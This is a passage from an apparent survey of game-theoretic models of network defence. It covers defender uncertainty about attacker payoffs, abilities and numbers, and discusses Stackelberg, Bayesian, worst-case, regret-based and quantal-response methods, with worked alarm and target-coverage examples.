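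Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Horák cites a 2008 result by Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk that deciding whether a good strategy exists in a partially observable stochastic game is NEXP^NP-complete, which means no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. By contrast, a single decision-maker who sees the state can find its best strategy in polynomial time.

*Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, by Horák and Bosanský, studies a middle case in which both players have private information about the state but see the same observations, so each can reconstruct what the other believes. Their algorithm closely approximates the value of games with hundreds of states. The model doesn't cover ordinary intrusions, in which only the defender sees the alerts.

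*HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) gave the first bound-tightening solver for zero-sum games with no restriction on who sees what that provably gets within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time, though that time can be very long. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) and *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) work on the same problem.

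### Learning when to respond to an intrusion

Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, keep the one-sided form and simplify the decisions. They treat intrusion response as an optimal stopping game, in which each player mainly decides when to act. The attacker decides when to start and stop an intrusion, and the defender decides when to take a defensive action. Hammar and Stadler compare the game with FlipIt, which is also about timing, but their defender receives alerts.

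They proved that optimal strategies in this game have thresholds. As in the server example, the defender acts once its belief in an intrusion passes a cut-off. An algorithm can therefore search for a few cut-offs instead of an action for every possible belief. Their algorithm adjusts the cut-offs by simulating the game repeatedly, with each side responding to the other's average past behaviour. It outperformed a state-of-the-art algorithm on their problem.

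Hammar and Stadler got their detection and false-alarm rates from alert statistics collected on an emulated copy of an IT infrastructure. They used these statistics in their simulations, then tested the learned strategies on the emulated system. In an earlier model by another team, the defender watches alerts from the intrusion detection program Snort. That model was too large to solve directly, so the team approximated it with a smaller one in which the defender sees the state.

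This line of work gives the attacker the same information as in Horák's one-sided games. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* uses this definition for its intrusion game. The defender therefore faces a partially observable decision problem against a fixed attacker, while the attacker, who sees the state, faces a fully observable one against a fixed defender. The recommended cut-offs have to work even though the attacker always knows how suspicious the defender is.

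### Networks with thousands of devices

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) studies much larger networks, with up to 10,000 devices in most tests. It uses CyGym, with a scenario named after the hacking group Volt Typhoon. Formally, each player has its own observation function, so neither side sees everything.

Their method builds on the double oracle algorithm, which starts with a few strategies for each side, finds an equilibrium among them, adds each side's best response to that equilibrium, and repeats. The method uses reinforcement learning to approximate the best responses because computing them exactly is infeasible. Lanier and Vorobeychik's addition, MetaDOAR, learns to score the devices and limits the player to acting on a few of the highest-scoring ones at each step.

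| Devices in the network | Devices considered per step | Utility per device with MetaDOAR | Utility per device with the best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 51.52 ± 23.49 | 50.01 ± 25.00 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.50 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.140 ± 0.007 | 0.070 ± 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.010 ± 0.002 | 0.007 ± 0.001 |

Each error range comes from only two runs. The utilities are also hard to interpret because they average the attacker's and the defender's results. Lanier and Vorobeychik define the game as zero-sum, which would make that average always 0. The simulated payoffs therefore can't be exactly opposite, and a higher average doesn't show that the defender is better protected.

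Their theoretical guarantee bounds how much a player can lose by ignoring most of the devices. To prove it, they assume that a player can work out the true state from its observations over time, which turns the partially observable problem into a fully observed one. This applies to both the attacker and the defender, so both effectively know the state in the proof, although they see only part of it in the simulation.

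The device-scoring program may also give the defender too much information. For each device, its input includes a flag, set from the simulator's true state, that shows whether the attacker owns the device. If the defender's copy of the program receives this flag, the defender knows which devices the attacker owns, which a real defender would have to infer from alerts.

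## Does the defender know what the attacker wants?

A defender can see every machine on its network and still not know what an intruder wants. Collins and colleagues think a defender would rarely know the attacker's utility function in the real world. But a defender who commits to a strategy needs that function to predict the attacker's response. In the alarm game, the function is specified by two numbers. The attacker gains 5 if the attack goes unnoticed and loses 1 if it sets off the alarm.

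### The price of a wrong guess

Suppose the defender trusts these numbers and commits to an alarm rate of 5/6, but a successful attack is really worth 9 to the attacker. Attacking then has an expected utility of 5/6 × (−1) + 1/6 × 9 = 2/3, and waiting gives 0, so the attacker attacks every time. The defender's expected utility is 5/6 × (−1) + 1/6 × (−5), or about −1.67.

In general, an attacker with a prize of v waits if the alarm rate is at least v/(v + 1). The table shows the defender's utility for three alarm rates.

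| What the defender assumes | Alarm rate | If the prize is 5 | If the prize is 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prize is 5 | 5/6 | −0.83 | −1.67 |
| The prize is 9 | 9/10 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Nothing | 1 | −1 | −1 |

A defender who knows nothing about the attacker can guarantee a payoff of −1 by always raising the alarm. Acting on the belief that the prize is 5 raises this payoff by 0.17 if the belief is correct and lowers it by 0.67 if it is wrong. If the prize can only be 5 or 9, the defender has to be more than 80 percent sure that it is 5 before acting on that belief is better on average than always raising the alarm.

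Overestimating the prize lowers the defender's payoff by 0.07 through unnecessary alarms, while underestimating it lowers the payoff by 0.77. The size of the underestimate hardly matters. A true prize of 5.01 does as much damage as one of 500, because the Stackelberg strategy leaves the attacker exactly indifferent between attacking and waiting, so any larger prize makes it attack. The same happens if the defender gets the prize right but the attacker minds being caught a little less than assumed.

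### A probability for each kind of attacker

A defender who can list the possible attackers and say how likely each one is can solve a Bayesian Stackelberg game. It chooses the mixed strategy x that maximises

Σ P(θ) U_D(x, BR(θ, x)),

where the sum runs over attacker types θ, P(θ) is the probability of each type, and BR(θ, x) is that type's best response to x. In the alarm game, let r be the probability that the prize is 9 rather than 5. An alarm rate of 5/6 gives the defender −(5/6)(1 + r) on average, and a rate of 9/10 gives −0.9 for certain. The lower rate is better only if r is below 8 percent.

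*A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Yin and Tambe, 2012) gives an example in which the defender can protect one of two targets. The two types of attacker differ only in what an unprotected target 2 is worth to them, which is 0 for the first type and 1 for the second.

| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect target 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 0 or 1 |
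| Protect target 2 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |

The attacker is of the first type 84 percent of the time. The defender's best strategy is to protect target 1 two thirds of the time. The first type then attacks target 1, which gives the defender 2/3, and the second attacks target 2, which gives it −1/3. The defender's average is about 0.507. If the defender split its time evenly, both types would attack target 1 and the defender would get 0.5 from each.

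So the defender accepts a worse result against the rarer attacker for little gain on average. The assumed share of that attacker is 16 percent, and the even split is better once the share passes 1/6, or about 16.7 percent. A one-point error in the estimate can therefore change the recommended strategy, though it would barely affect the defender's average result. A large error would matter more, since the defender would average 0.17 instead of 0.5 if the two types were equally common.

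The computation is also hard. The standard approach goes through every way of assigning a target to each type, solves a linear program for the best strategy that makes each type choose its assigned target, and compares the results. With 5 targets and 50 types there are 5⁵⁰ assignments, about 10³⁵. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. According to Yin and Tambe, earlier solvers could not handle more than about 50 types, even with five actions per player. Their own program, HUNTER, computes upper bounds that let it discard whole groups of assignments, and it ran orders of magnitude faster.

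The defender's best strategy is also hard to approximate in general. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) proves that with τ attacker types, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/τ of the best achievable utility, unless P = NP. When utilities are never negative, the defender can already guarantee that fraction in expectation by picking a type at random and playing the best strategy against it, because the guess is right with probability 1/τ.

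In many settings the uncertainty is a continuous range of payoffs and not a short list of types. Yin and Tambe handle this by drawing many sample types from the distribution and solving the game for those. Chatterjee and colleagues propose to build the distribution itself from a chain of simpler ones:

Pr(u) = Σ Pr(u | s′, a, θ, s) Pr(s′ | a, θ, s) Pr(a | θ, s) Pr(θ | s) Pr(s).

Here u is the attacker's payoff, s and s′ are the system's state before and after the move, and a is the pair of actions. The formula replaces one unknown number with five sets of probabilities, which would be estimated from incident data, simulations and expert judgement. A security team may have records of how often an exploit works, but it has much less evidence for estimating Pr(θ | s), the probability of each type of attacker in state s.

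A defender can also correct its probabilities during play. Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* for companies that run many small energy sources, such as home batteries, as if they were one power station. The defender makes small secret changes to the output of some devices and checks whether the expected traces appear in voltage readings from others. It then updates its belief about the attacker's profile, which covers the type, aggressiveness and stealth of the attack.

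Like Harsanyi's games, all these methods require the defender to know the complete payoffs of every attacker it might face. Some users have accepted this requirement. Los Angeles International Airport, for example, has used ARMOR, which is based on a solver for Bayesian Stackelberg games, to place road checkpoints and plan canine patrols.

### Ranges and worst cases

If the defender can list the types but has no probabilities for them, it can maximise its utility against whichever type is worst for it:

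max over x of min over θ of U_D(x, BR(θ, x)).

The list of types can also be infinite. The defender may know only an interval for each of the attacker's payoffs, in which case every combination of values within those intervals is a type. If the prize in the alarm game is known to be between 3 and 9, an alarm rate of 9/10 gives the defender the best guaranteed payoff, −0.9, whatever the prize's true value. The lower end of the interval doesn't affect this result. As the upper end rises, the alarm rate approaches 1 and the guaranteed payoff approaches −1, which is what a defender who knows nothing can guarantee.

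A game from Letchford and colleagues can be read as having one guard and two targets. The defender gets 1 if the guard is at the attacked target and 0 otherwise. The attacker gets 0 if it meets the guard and otherwise gets the target's value, which may differ between the targets and which the defender knows only to be between 1 and 2. Given that range, the attacker will certainly choose a target that is guarded less than a third of the time. If each target is guarded between one third and two thirds of the time, it might choose either. The most the defender can guarantee is 1/2, by guarding each target half the time. A defender who knew that the targets were worth 2 and 1 could guard the more valuable one two thirds of the time, leave the attacker indifferent, and get 2/3.

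Worst-case problems are no easier to solve than Bayesian ones. Letchford and colleagues proved that the interval version is NP-hard. With a finite list of types, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish games in which the defender can guarantee 1 from those in which it can guarantee only 0, unless P = NP.

A worst-case defender can end up planning entirely around an attacker it will probably never meet. Regret methods try to correct this. The regret of a strategy against a type is the difference between what the defender gets and what it could have got by knowing the type in advance. The defender then chooses

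min over x of max over θ of [max over x′ of U_D(x′, BR(θ, x′)) − U_D(x, BR(θ, x))].

With a prize between 3 and 9, this gives the same alarm rate as before, 9/10, and the regret is at most 0.15. The two methods part ways if the prize could be anything from 0 upwards. The worst-case defender always raises the alarm. Its regret could be as high as 1, because the attacker might not want anything and all the alarms would be wasted. The alarm rate that minimises the largest regret is 5/6. At that rate the defender may waste 5/6 on an attacker who was never going to attack, or get −5/3 against one whose prize is just above 5, when it could have had about −5/6 by knowing the prize. The regret is 5/6 in both cases. (The match with the original rate of 5/6 is a coincidence. Here the figure comes from the defender's own breach loss, which also happens to be 5.)

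So a defender with no information about the prize gets two different recommendations, and the choice between them depends on how willing it is to risk a result of −1.67. A company that could not survive a breach should prefer the worst-case rule.

Many modellers avoid the issue by assuming that the game is zero-sum. Galinkin describes one such model, by Khouzani and others, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The defender then solves

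max over x of min over a of U_D(x, a),

where a is any action the attacker might take. The solution is called a maximin strategy, and computing it requires only the defender's own utilities. In the alarm game it is to raise the alarm every time.

The zero-sum assumption is often false. A thief who sells stolen records for a few thousand dollars can cost a hospital millions. A defence chosen under this assumption still guarantees the defender at least the maximin value, whatever the attacker's preferences, because it allows for every action the attacker could take. The defender gives up the chance to exploit the attacker's real preferences, which is worth 0.17 in the alarm game if the prize is 5.

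### Learning from attacks

A defender who faces the same attacker repeatedly can try to infer its preferences from what it does. Letchford and colleagues start from a geometrical fact. For each of the attacker's actions, the defender's mixed strategies that make this action a best response form a convex region, and flat boundaries separate the regions. The defender doesn't need the payoffs themselves if it can find the boundaries. Their algorithm has three main steps:

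1. Commit to randomly chosen mixed strategies until every action with a reasonably large region has appeared as a response.
2. Search between two strategies that drew different responses, halving the distance each time, to find a point on the boundary. Repeat for enough points to reconstruct the whole boundary.
3. When all the boundaries are known, find the best strategy in each region by linear programming and choose the best of these.

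In the alarm game the only boundary is the alarm rate at which the attacker stops attacking. A defender that tries a rate of 0.5 sees an attack, so it tries 0.75 and sees another, then tries 0.875 and sees none. After seven trials it knows that the boundary is between 0.828 and 0.836. Four of the seven trials draw an attack, and the defender loses 10.99 in total, against 7 if it had raised the alarm every time. Settling at 0.836 saves 0.16 per round compared with always raising the alarm, so the defender needs about 25 more rounds to recover the extra loss. Each round has to last long enough for the attacker to learn the new alarm rate, which could take weeks or months. Letchford and colleagues concede that the costs of learning may be too high for real security applications.

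Their bound on the number of trials is of the order of Fk log k + dk²L, where k is the number of attacker actions, d the number of defender actions, L the precision in bits, and 1/F the smallest relevant region's share of the strategy space. This is manageable for small games, but d can be enormous in target-coverage games, where ten guards can cover 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways. The algorithm in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) needs no prior information about the attacker's payoffs, and its number of trials grows only polynomially with the size of the game's description.

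These algorithms learn about one attacker with fixed preferences. In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) studied a defender who faces a sequence of attackers, who may be of different types. The sequence need not follow any pattern, so there may be no stable preferences to learn. The defender aims to do nearly as well, on average, as the best single mixed strategy in hindsight.

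The original algorithm had to keep track of too many strategies to run in polynomial time. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) applies a different algorithm to the same model and gets an average regret of at most 2√(k/T), where k is now the number of types and T the number of days. With three types, this bound is 0.2 after 300 days, in normalised units. Reducing the bound to 0.02 takes 30,000 days, or about 82 years. It covers the worst possible sequence of attackers, so a real defender might learn much faster. But the defender in this model still has to know how each type would respond to any strategy, which is most of the knowledge that learning was meant to replace.

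### Attackers who feign other preferences

The defender can learn what the attacker wants only if the attacks reveal it. Letchford and colleagues assume either that a new attacker arrives each round or that the attacker never thinks ahead, to rule out attacks meant to mislead the defender.

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, show what can happen when the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs. In their example, one guard can protect either of two targets, A or B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing if the target is guarded. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three quarters of the time. The attacker's expected gain is then 0.75 from either target. It attacks A, and the defender's expected payoff is −0.25.

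Now suppose the attacker behaves throughout the learning phase as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and guards each half the time. The attacker keeps attacking A and gets 1.5, while the defender gets −0.5. The defender cannot detect the deception through observation, because the attacker behaves exactly as one who valued A at 1 would.

The defender's even split is its maximin strategy, which it could have computed without learning anything. Gan and colleagues proved that in target-coverage games of this kind, it is always optimal for the attacker to steer the defender to a maximin strategy. Whatever the defender learns, it will never accept less than its maximin value, so the target the attacker hits must have at least enough coverage to give the defender that value. There is a maximin strategy that gives each target exactly this much coverage,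 so no other pretence can get the attacker a less protected target.

Their remedy is for the defender to commit to a policy, a rule that fixes in advance which strategy it will play against each type it identifies. Suppose the attacker in the example has only two possible types, one that values A at 3 and one that values both targets at 1. If the defender identifies the first type, it guards A and B with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. If it identifies the second, it guards them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.49. A genuine second-type attacker now strictly prefers B, so a first-type attacker posing as the second must also attack B. This gives it 0.51, less than the 0.75 it gets by being honest. The defender loses only 0.01 against the genuine second type.

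The rule has to treat the types differently. If the defender lowered B's coverage by a hundredth whatever it learned, an honest attacker of the first type would also switch to B, and the defender would get −0.76.

Gan and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for the best policy against a finite set of attacker types. They score a policy by the worst ratio of the defender's payoff to what it would get if the attacker were honest. In random games, a defender that ignored manipulation usually lost little. It lost much more when the possible types included one whose interests were exactly opposed to its own, since every other type could then imitate that one.

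A policy can also do better than the ordinary Bayesian solution. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas. Half of the time, the poacher gains 3 from poaching successfully in area 1 or 1/3 in area 2. The other half of the time, the poacher gains 1 in either area. The poacher loses 1 if caught. The ranger gains 1 from catching the poacher in area 1 or 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 if the poaching succeeds.

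The best single strategy against both types is to split the time evenly, which gives the ranger 0. A policy does better:

- For a poacher who prefers area 1, the ranger patrols that area three quarters of the time. The poacher attacks there, and the ranger gets 0.5.
- For a poacher who values the areas equally, the ranger splits its time almost evenly but leaves area 2 very slightly more exposed. The poacher attacks area 2, and the ranger gets −0.005.

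The first poacher gains nothing by imitating the second, because they would have to attack area 2, which is worth −1/3 to them. The ranger gets about 0.25 on average. In general Stackelberg games, finding or even approximating the best policy is NP-hard.

The attacker's side of the problem is much easier. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that the follower can compute the most profitable false payoffs in polynomial time in any finite Stackelberg game, if it can pretend to have any payoffs. They credit Nguyen and Xu with an earlier study of this kind of deception in security games. If the defender learns only from the attacker's responses, the attacker can lead it to any outcome that gives the defender at least its maximin value. It does this by responding to every other defender strategy in the way that hurts the defender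 most.

By this test, an attacker in the alarm game has no reason to pretend. The defender's maximin value is −1, and it gets at least that much only when the attacker waits or attacks against a permanent alarm. Neither outcome gives the attacker more than the 0 it gets by being honest.

But this relies on the attacker keeping up its pretence for ever. Suppose it pretends its prize is only 1, by waiting whenever the alarm rate is at least 1/2. The defender settles at 1/2. The attacker then drops the pretence and attacks, which gives it an expected utility of 2 and the defender −3. Gan and colleagues exclude such a switch from their model of target-coverage games, partly because it would alert the defender. That is reasonable for a poacher who comes back every month, but an intruder who needs to copy a customer database once may not care if the defender finds out afterwards.

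### Planning for an attacker who makes mistakes

A defender can also protect itself by assuming that the attacker is less than perfectly rational. The usual model is quantal response, in which the attacker chooses action j with probability

exp(λU_j) / Σ exp(λU_k),

where U_j is its expected utility from j and the sum runs over all its actions. The parameter λ measures rationality. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a perfect best response. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and actions that are equally good are equally likely.

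Because of this last property, the Stackelberg strategy does badly against a quantal attacker. Its alarm rate of 5/6 leaves the attacker indifferent, so a quantal attacker attacks half the time, whatever its λ. The defender expects −0.83, assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, but gets −1.25. The usual fix is to raise the alarm rate slightly so that the attacker prefers to wait, but this isn't enough against an attacker who barely notices small differences. The table gives the best alarm rates against quantal attackers with a prize of 5.

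| λ | Best alarm rate | Defender's utility | Largest prize at which a perfectly rational attacker would still wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.973 | −0.99 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.893 | −0.91 | 8.3 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.833 | −0.83 | 5 |

The last column shows why planning for mistakes can also protect against misjudged payoffs. A defender who plans for λ = 10 is safe if the prize turns out to be 8, but not if it is 9.

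*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of insurance on two simulated networks, with 8 and 16 nodes. The defender commits to a probability of placing a decoy at each node, and the attacker sees the probabilities but not where the decoys are. Both sides' payoffs come from the severity scores of real vulnerabilities.

In 144 scenarios, the defender planned for one value of λ and faced an attacker with the same or a different value. The scenarios combine six assumed values, six true values, the two networks and two versions of the severity scores. The strategy that allowed for mistakes beat the Stackelberg strategy in all of them. It also won by 46 to 175 percent in all 25 variations of the game's parameters, such as the reward for catching an attacker.

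The first result applies less broadly to unknown preferences than it seems to, because the defender misjudges only the attacker's rationality in these scenarios. The payoffs are common knowledge, and the quantal response formula requires them. The advantage was also small in the 16-node game with the newer scores, between 0.03 and 0.49 on a utility of about −77. In the same network with the older scores, the Stackelberg strategy was expected to yield −63 but yielded about −80, because the defender's losses differed far more among the tied targets.

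The percentages are even harder to interpret because utilities have no natural zero. Adding a constant to every payoff would change the percentages without changing anyone's behaviour. Rahman and colleagues rescale the payoffs for each variation and warn against comparing utilities between variations. The variations include the same capture reward and escape penalty as the main game, where the gain with the newer scores was under 1 percent. Rahman and colleagues describe the absolute margins as modest and base their argument on how consistent the advantage is.

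A more useful test fixed the defender's strategy at λ = 2 and varied how the attacker makes decisions. This strategy did better than the Stackelberg strategy against 12 of the 18 attackers and about as well against two. The largest gain, 1.08, was against an attacker who settled near-ties in the way worst for the defender. The strategy did worse by 0.12 to 0.24 against the other four, who mostly picked the single best target or reasoned one step ahead. Those losses are small enough to be worth risking for a defender who isn't sure how carefully its attackers choose.

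Quantal response also assumes that the attacker's errors are independent across targets. If two equally attractive servers each draw half of the attacks, the model predicts that after an exact copy of one is added, the original and its copy will together draw two thirds. A real intruder might well treat the two copies as one option. Rahman and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, along with their use of λ values from experiments on physical security.

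### When the attacker needs to know what the defender wants

An attacker that can't see the defender's strategy needs to know the defender's utilities to work it out. The attacker also needs this information to feign preferences well, because the defender's losses determine which strategy the defender will adopt after being misled.

Modellers more often assume that the attacker knows what the defender wants than the other way around. Among the 41 papers on intrusion detection and persistent threats that Collins and colleagues reviewed, seven assume that the attacker knows the defender's utility function while the defender doesn't know the attacker's, and none assumes the reverse. This makes some sense as a worst case, since an outsider can often guess that a hospital wants its systems running and its records private, though not how many false alarms it would accept to prevent a breach.

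## Does the defender know what the attacker can do, and how many attackers there are?

A defender who knows what an attacker wants still has to know what it can do, which is easily confused with knowing what it has done. In the alarm game, the defender knows the attacker's two possible moves but doesn't see which one it chooses. A defender who finds an intruder's program on a server, but has no idea what else the intruder can run, has seen one move without knowing the full set of actions available to the attacker (its action set).

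### One attack or two

Korzhyk and colleagues describe a small game in which one guard can cover either of two targets, and the right defence depends on how many targets the attacker can hit at once.

| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

An attacker with one attack always hits target 1, because it gains more from hitting target 1 guarded than target 2 unguarded. The defender should therefore guard target 1, and then loses nothing. An attacker with two attacks hits both targets, so the defender should guard target 2, where a guard prevents a larger loss.

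| Guard covers | One attack | Two attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Target 2 | −1 | −1 |

A wrong guess lowers the defender's payoff by 1 in either case. If the defender has a probability for each case, it should cover target 1 when two attacks are less likely than one. If it has no probabilities and wants the highest guaranteed payoff, it should cover target 2.

The defender's best strategy doesn't always depend on the number of attacks. If three targets are identical, one guard should divide its time equally among them whether the attacker has one attack or two. Korzhyk and colleagues proved a more general result for games in which the attacker can't see the coverage and each guard covers one target. If the single attack falls on no target with probability above 1/L, an equilibrium strategy for the defender against one attack is also an equilibrium strategy against L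 attacks. With L attacks, the attacker can multiply every target's attack probability by L. This makes a guard L times as useful everywhere, so the defender has no reason to move it. The two-target game doesn't meet the condition because the single attack always falls on target 1.

*Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) studies the same kind of mistake in patrolling. It measures the effect of guessing the wrong number of attacks by both the ratio and the difference between the defender's utilities with the wrong and the right number. In the two-target game, the ratio is 2 if there are really two attacks and undefined if there is one, so the difference is the safer measure. The paper also proposes two algorithms for a defender who knows nothing about the number of attacks and must adjust as they arrive.

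### A type for each set of tools

Harsanyi's types can represent a defender's uncertainty about what an attacker can do. Suppose a defender can monitor one of two servers, A or B, and monitoring stops any attack there. The defender loses 10 if A is breached and 4 if B is, and the attacker gains the same amount. The attacker knows how to break into B, and with probability r also has an exploit for A. The model has two types of attacker, one with the exploit and one without, and gives the second type such a low payoff for attacking A that it never does so.

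If the attacker sees the monitoring probabilities, the defender has two sensible strategies. It can always monitor B, which loses 10 whenever the attacker has the exploit, or 10r on average, or it can monitor A five sevenths of the time, which loses about 2.86 on average against either type. The second strategy is better if r is above 2/7 (about 29 percent).

Each set of exploits an attacker might have is a separate type, so n exploits give 2ⁿ types. Six exploits give 64 types, more than the earlier Bayesian Stackelberg solvers could handle.

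*CyGym* uses this method for zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the defender doesn't know about. It describes each possible exploit by features such as the operating system, application and versions it works on. Both players know a probability distribution over these descriptions, but only the attacker knows which exploit it has. The attacker receives an infinite penalty for using any other exploit. The defender maximises its average utility over the distribution. Once the attacker uses the exploit, the defender adds it to the set of known actions. If the attacker might have several exploits, the defender also needs a probability distribution over how many it has.

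*CyGym* treats the shared distribution as a weak requirement because it can be uniform. But the probabilities a uniform distribution assigns depend on how the modeller describes the exploits. If each version of each application counts as one possibility, an application with 20 versions gets 20 times the probability of an application with only one version.

In a simulated game with one known exploit and one secret one, the computed defence lost 32 on average against the computed attack. Doing nothing lost 108, and a fixed routine of weekly scans and monthly resets lost 1,500. This mostly confirms that the algorithm found an approximate equilibrium. The simulator takes its exploits from the US government's public database of vulnerabilities, so even the exploit the defender doesn't know about is publicly listed.

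Watching an attacker reveals only part of what it can do. *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026) models two attackers running for a target area while one defender tries to catch them. The defender sees how fast they have run so far but doesn't know their top speeds, so they can mislead it by running slower than they can. Their past speed is only a lower limit on their top speed. Similarly, an intruder's past attacks leave no record of exploits it hasn't used.

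### Methods that nobody has listed

The defender can assign probabilities only to the attacker types it has listed. Suppose the company in the server example also has a forgotten test machine, C, through which an intruder could do 10 units of damage. C isn't in the defender's game, so the defender won't monitor it, whatever the value of r. The worst-case strategy guarantees a loss of at most 2.86 against every attack in the model, but an attack through C causes a loss of 10.

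A defender who gives the correct model zero probability can't learn that it is correct, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and the result is still zero. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* gives the example of a defender who blocks all incoming connections after an intrusion. Under every model the defender considers, this is certain to stop the attack. But the intruder has installed a backdoor that works through outgoing connections, so none of those models is correct.

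A defender can list unknown attack methods if it describes them coarsely enough. Sayed, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks*, represent a zero-day as an extra link in an attack graph, which gives the attacker a route from one machine to another that the defender doesn't know exists. The defender only has to consider which two machines a flaw might connect, without knowing what the flaw is. In their seven-machine example, whose known links form a tree, there are at most 36 such links.

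They first compute where to put honeypots on the known graph. Then they add one secret link at a time, measure how much it helps the attacker against those honeypots, and use the results to rearrange the honeypots. The best response to a particular secret link would be better still, but the defender can't play it without knowing the link. Testing one link at a time keeps the computation small but misses combinations of links. In the example, one secret link runs from machine 2 to machine 3 and another from 3 to 5, so the analysis leaves out the route that uses both.

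*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) instead removes nodes from the defender's view. In its simulations, the defender could inspect only a random part of the attack graph, such as 75 percent of the nodes, while the attacker could use all of it. As expected, the defences did worse. Such an experiment can estimate how much an incomplete list hurts the defender, but only if the modeller knows what is missing from the list.

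Game theorists have also modelled players who are unaware of some moves. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that Harsanyi's method assumes that every player is aware of all possible moves. They replace the single game with a collection that contains the real game as the modeller sees it and each game that some player might take to be the real one. Each player has a strategy for every game it might believe in. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each of these strategies is a best response within its own game. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists. A player can also become aware of a move during play, for example when an opponent uses it.

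A player may suspect that its opponent has moves it can't conceive of. Halpern and Rêgo represent these with a "virtual move", to which the player assigns its best guess of the payoffs, much as a chess program scores a position it can't analyse further. In their security example, one side in a war suspects that the other has an unknown weapon, and this suspicion might encourage it to seek peace.

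For a network, including a virtual move favours defences that work regardless of how the attack is carried out. Suppose offline backups cost 1 and reduce the damage from an unlisted attack from 10 to 2. They are worth buying for this benefit alone if the chance of such an attack is above 1/8. The defender no longer has to describe the attack, but it still has to estimate how likely and how damaging it is.

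### Can a defender know every move and still face a stealthy attacker?

By the usual definitions, a defender can know the attacker's action set even when attacks are stealthy, because stealth hides what the attacker has done, not what it could do. Collins and colleagues disagree, calling stealthy attack and a known action set "fundamentally incompatible". In FlipIt, however, the defender knows the attacker's only kind of move, never sees it happen, and can still compute an equilibrium. In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, both sides know all the nodes, costs and budgets, and the distribution of attack times, but the defender can't tell which nodes the attacker controls.

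An attacker can be stealthy even when the defender sees its actions. In an example from *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2018), an attacker and a legitimate user have the same actions, and either can ask for higher privileges on a system. The defender doesn't know which of them is asking. Suppose that granting a legitimate request gains the defender 1 and refusing it loses 1, while granting an attacker's request loses 8 and refusing it gains 1. If both kinds of user ask, the defender should grant the request when the probability of an attacker is below 2/11, or about 18 percent.

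The survey's claim also depends on the assumption that attackers stay hidden by using methods the defender doesn't know. *Strategic Evolution of Adversaries Against Temporal Platform Diversity Active Cyber Defenses* (2014) makes this assumption, so in its model a defender can't detect an attack it doesn't know about. But the model has exactly one possible exploit for each platform, so a defender could know every exploit and still fail to detect any use of them. An attack can also use an unknown method without staying hidden. Ransomware that gets in through an undisclosed flaw, for example, becomes obvious as soon as it locks the files.

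The claim is much stronger as a criticism of realism, since well-resourced intruders probably do have tools that their victims have never heard of. How much this matters depends on how detailed the model is. FlipIt doesn't list exploits, so a new one only lowers the cost of the attacker's move, and the defender has to estimate that cost correctly. Collins and colleagues accept the assumption in models of moving target defence that restrict the attacker to published vulnerabilities, because commercial scanners can find these.

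### How many attackers?

The number of attackers doesn't always matter. If several attackers with the same payoffs watch the defender in the alarm game, and one alarm catches them all, each waits when the alarm rate is 5/6, so the defender should choose that rate however many attackers there are.

Suppose the defender in the two-target game expects two attacks from two internet addresses. If one person controls both addresses, they will hit both targets, and the defender should cover target 2. If the addresses belong to two people who act independently and have the payoffs in the table, both will hit target 1, and the defender should cover that. The defender therefore needs attribution, or working out who is responsible for an attack. It could eventually do this by seeing which targets are hit, but it has to place the guard before the first attack.

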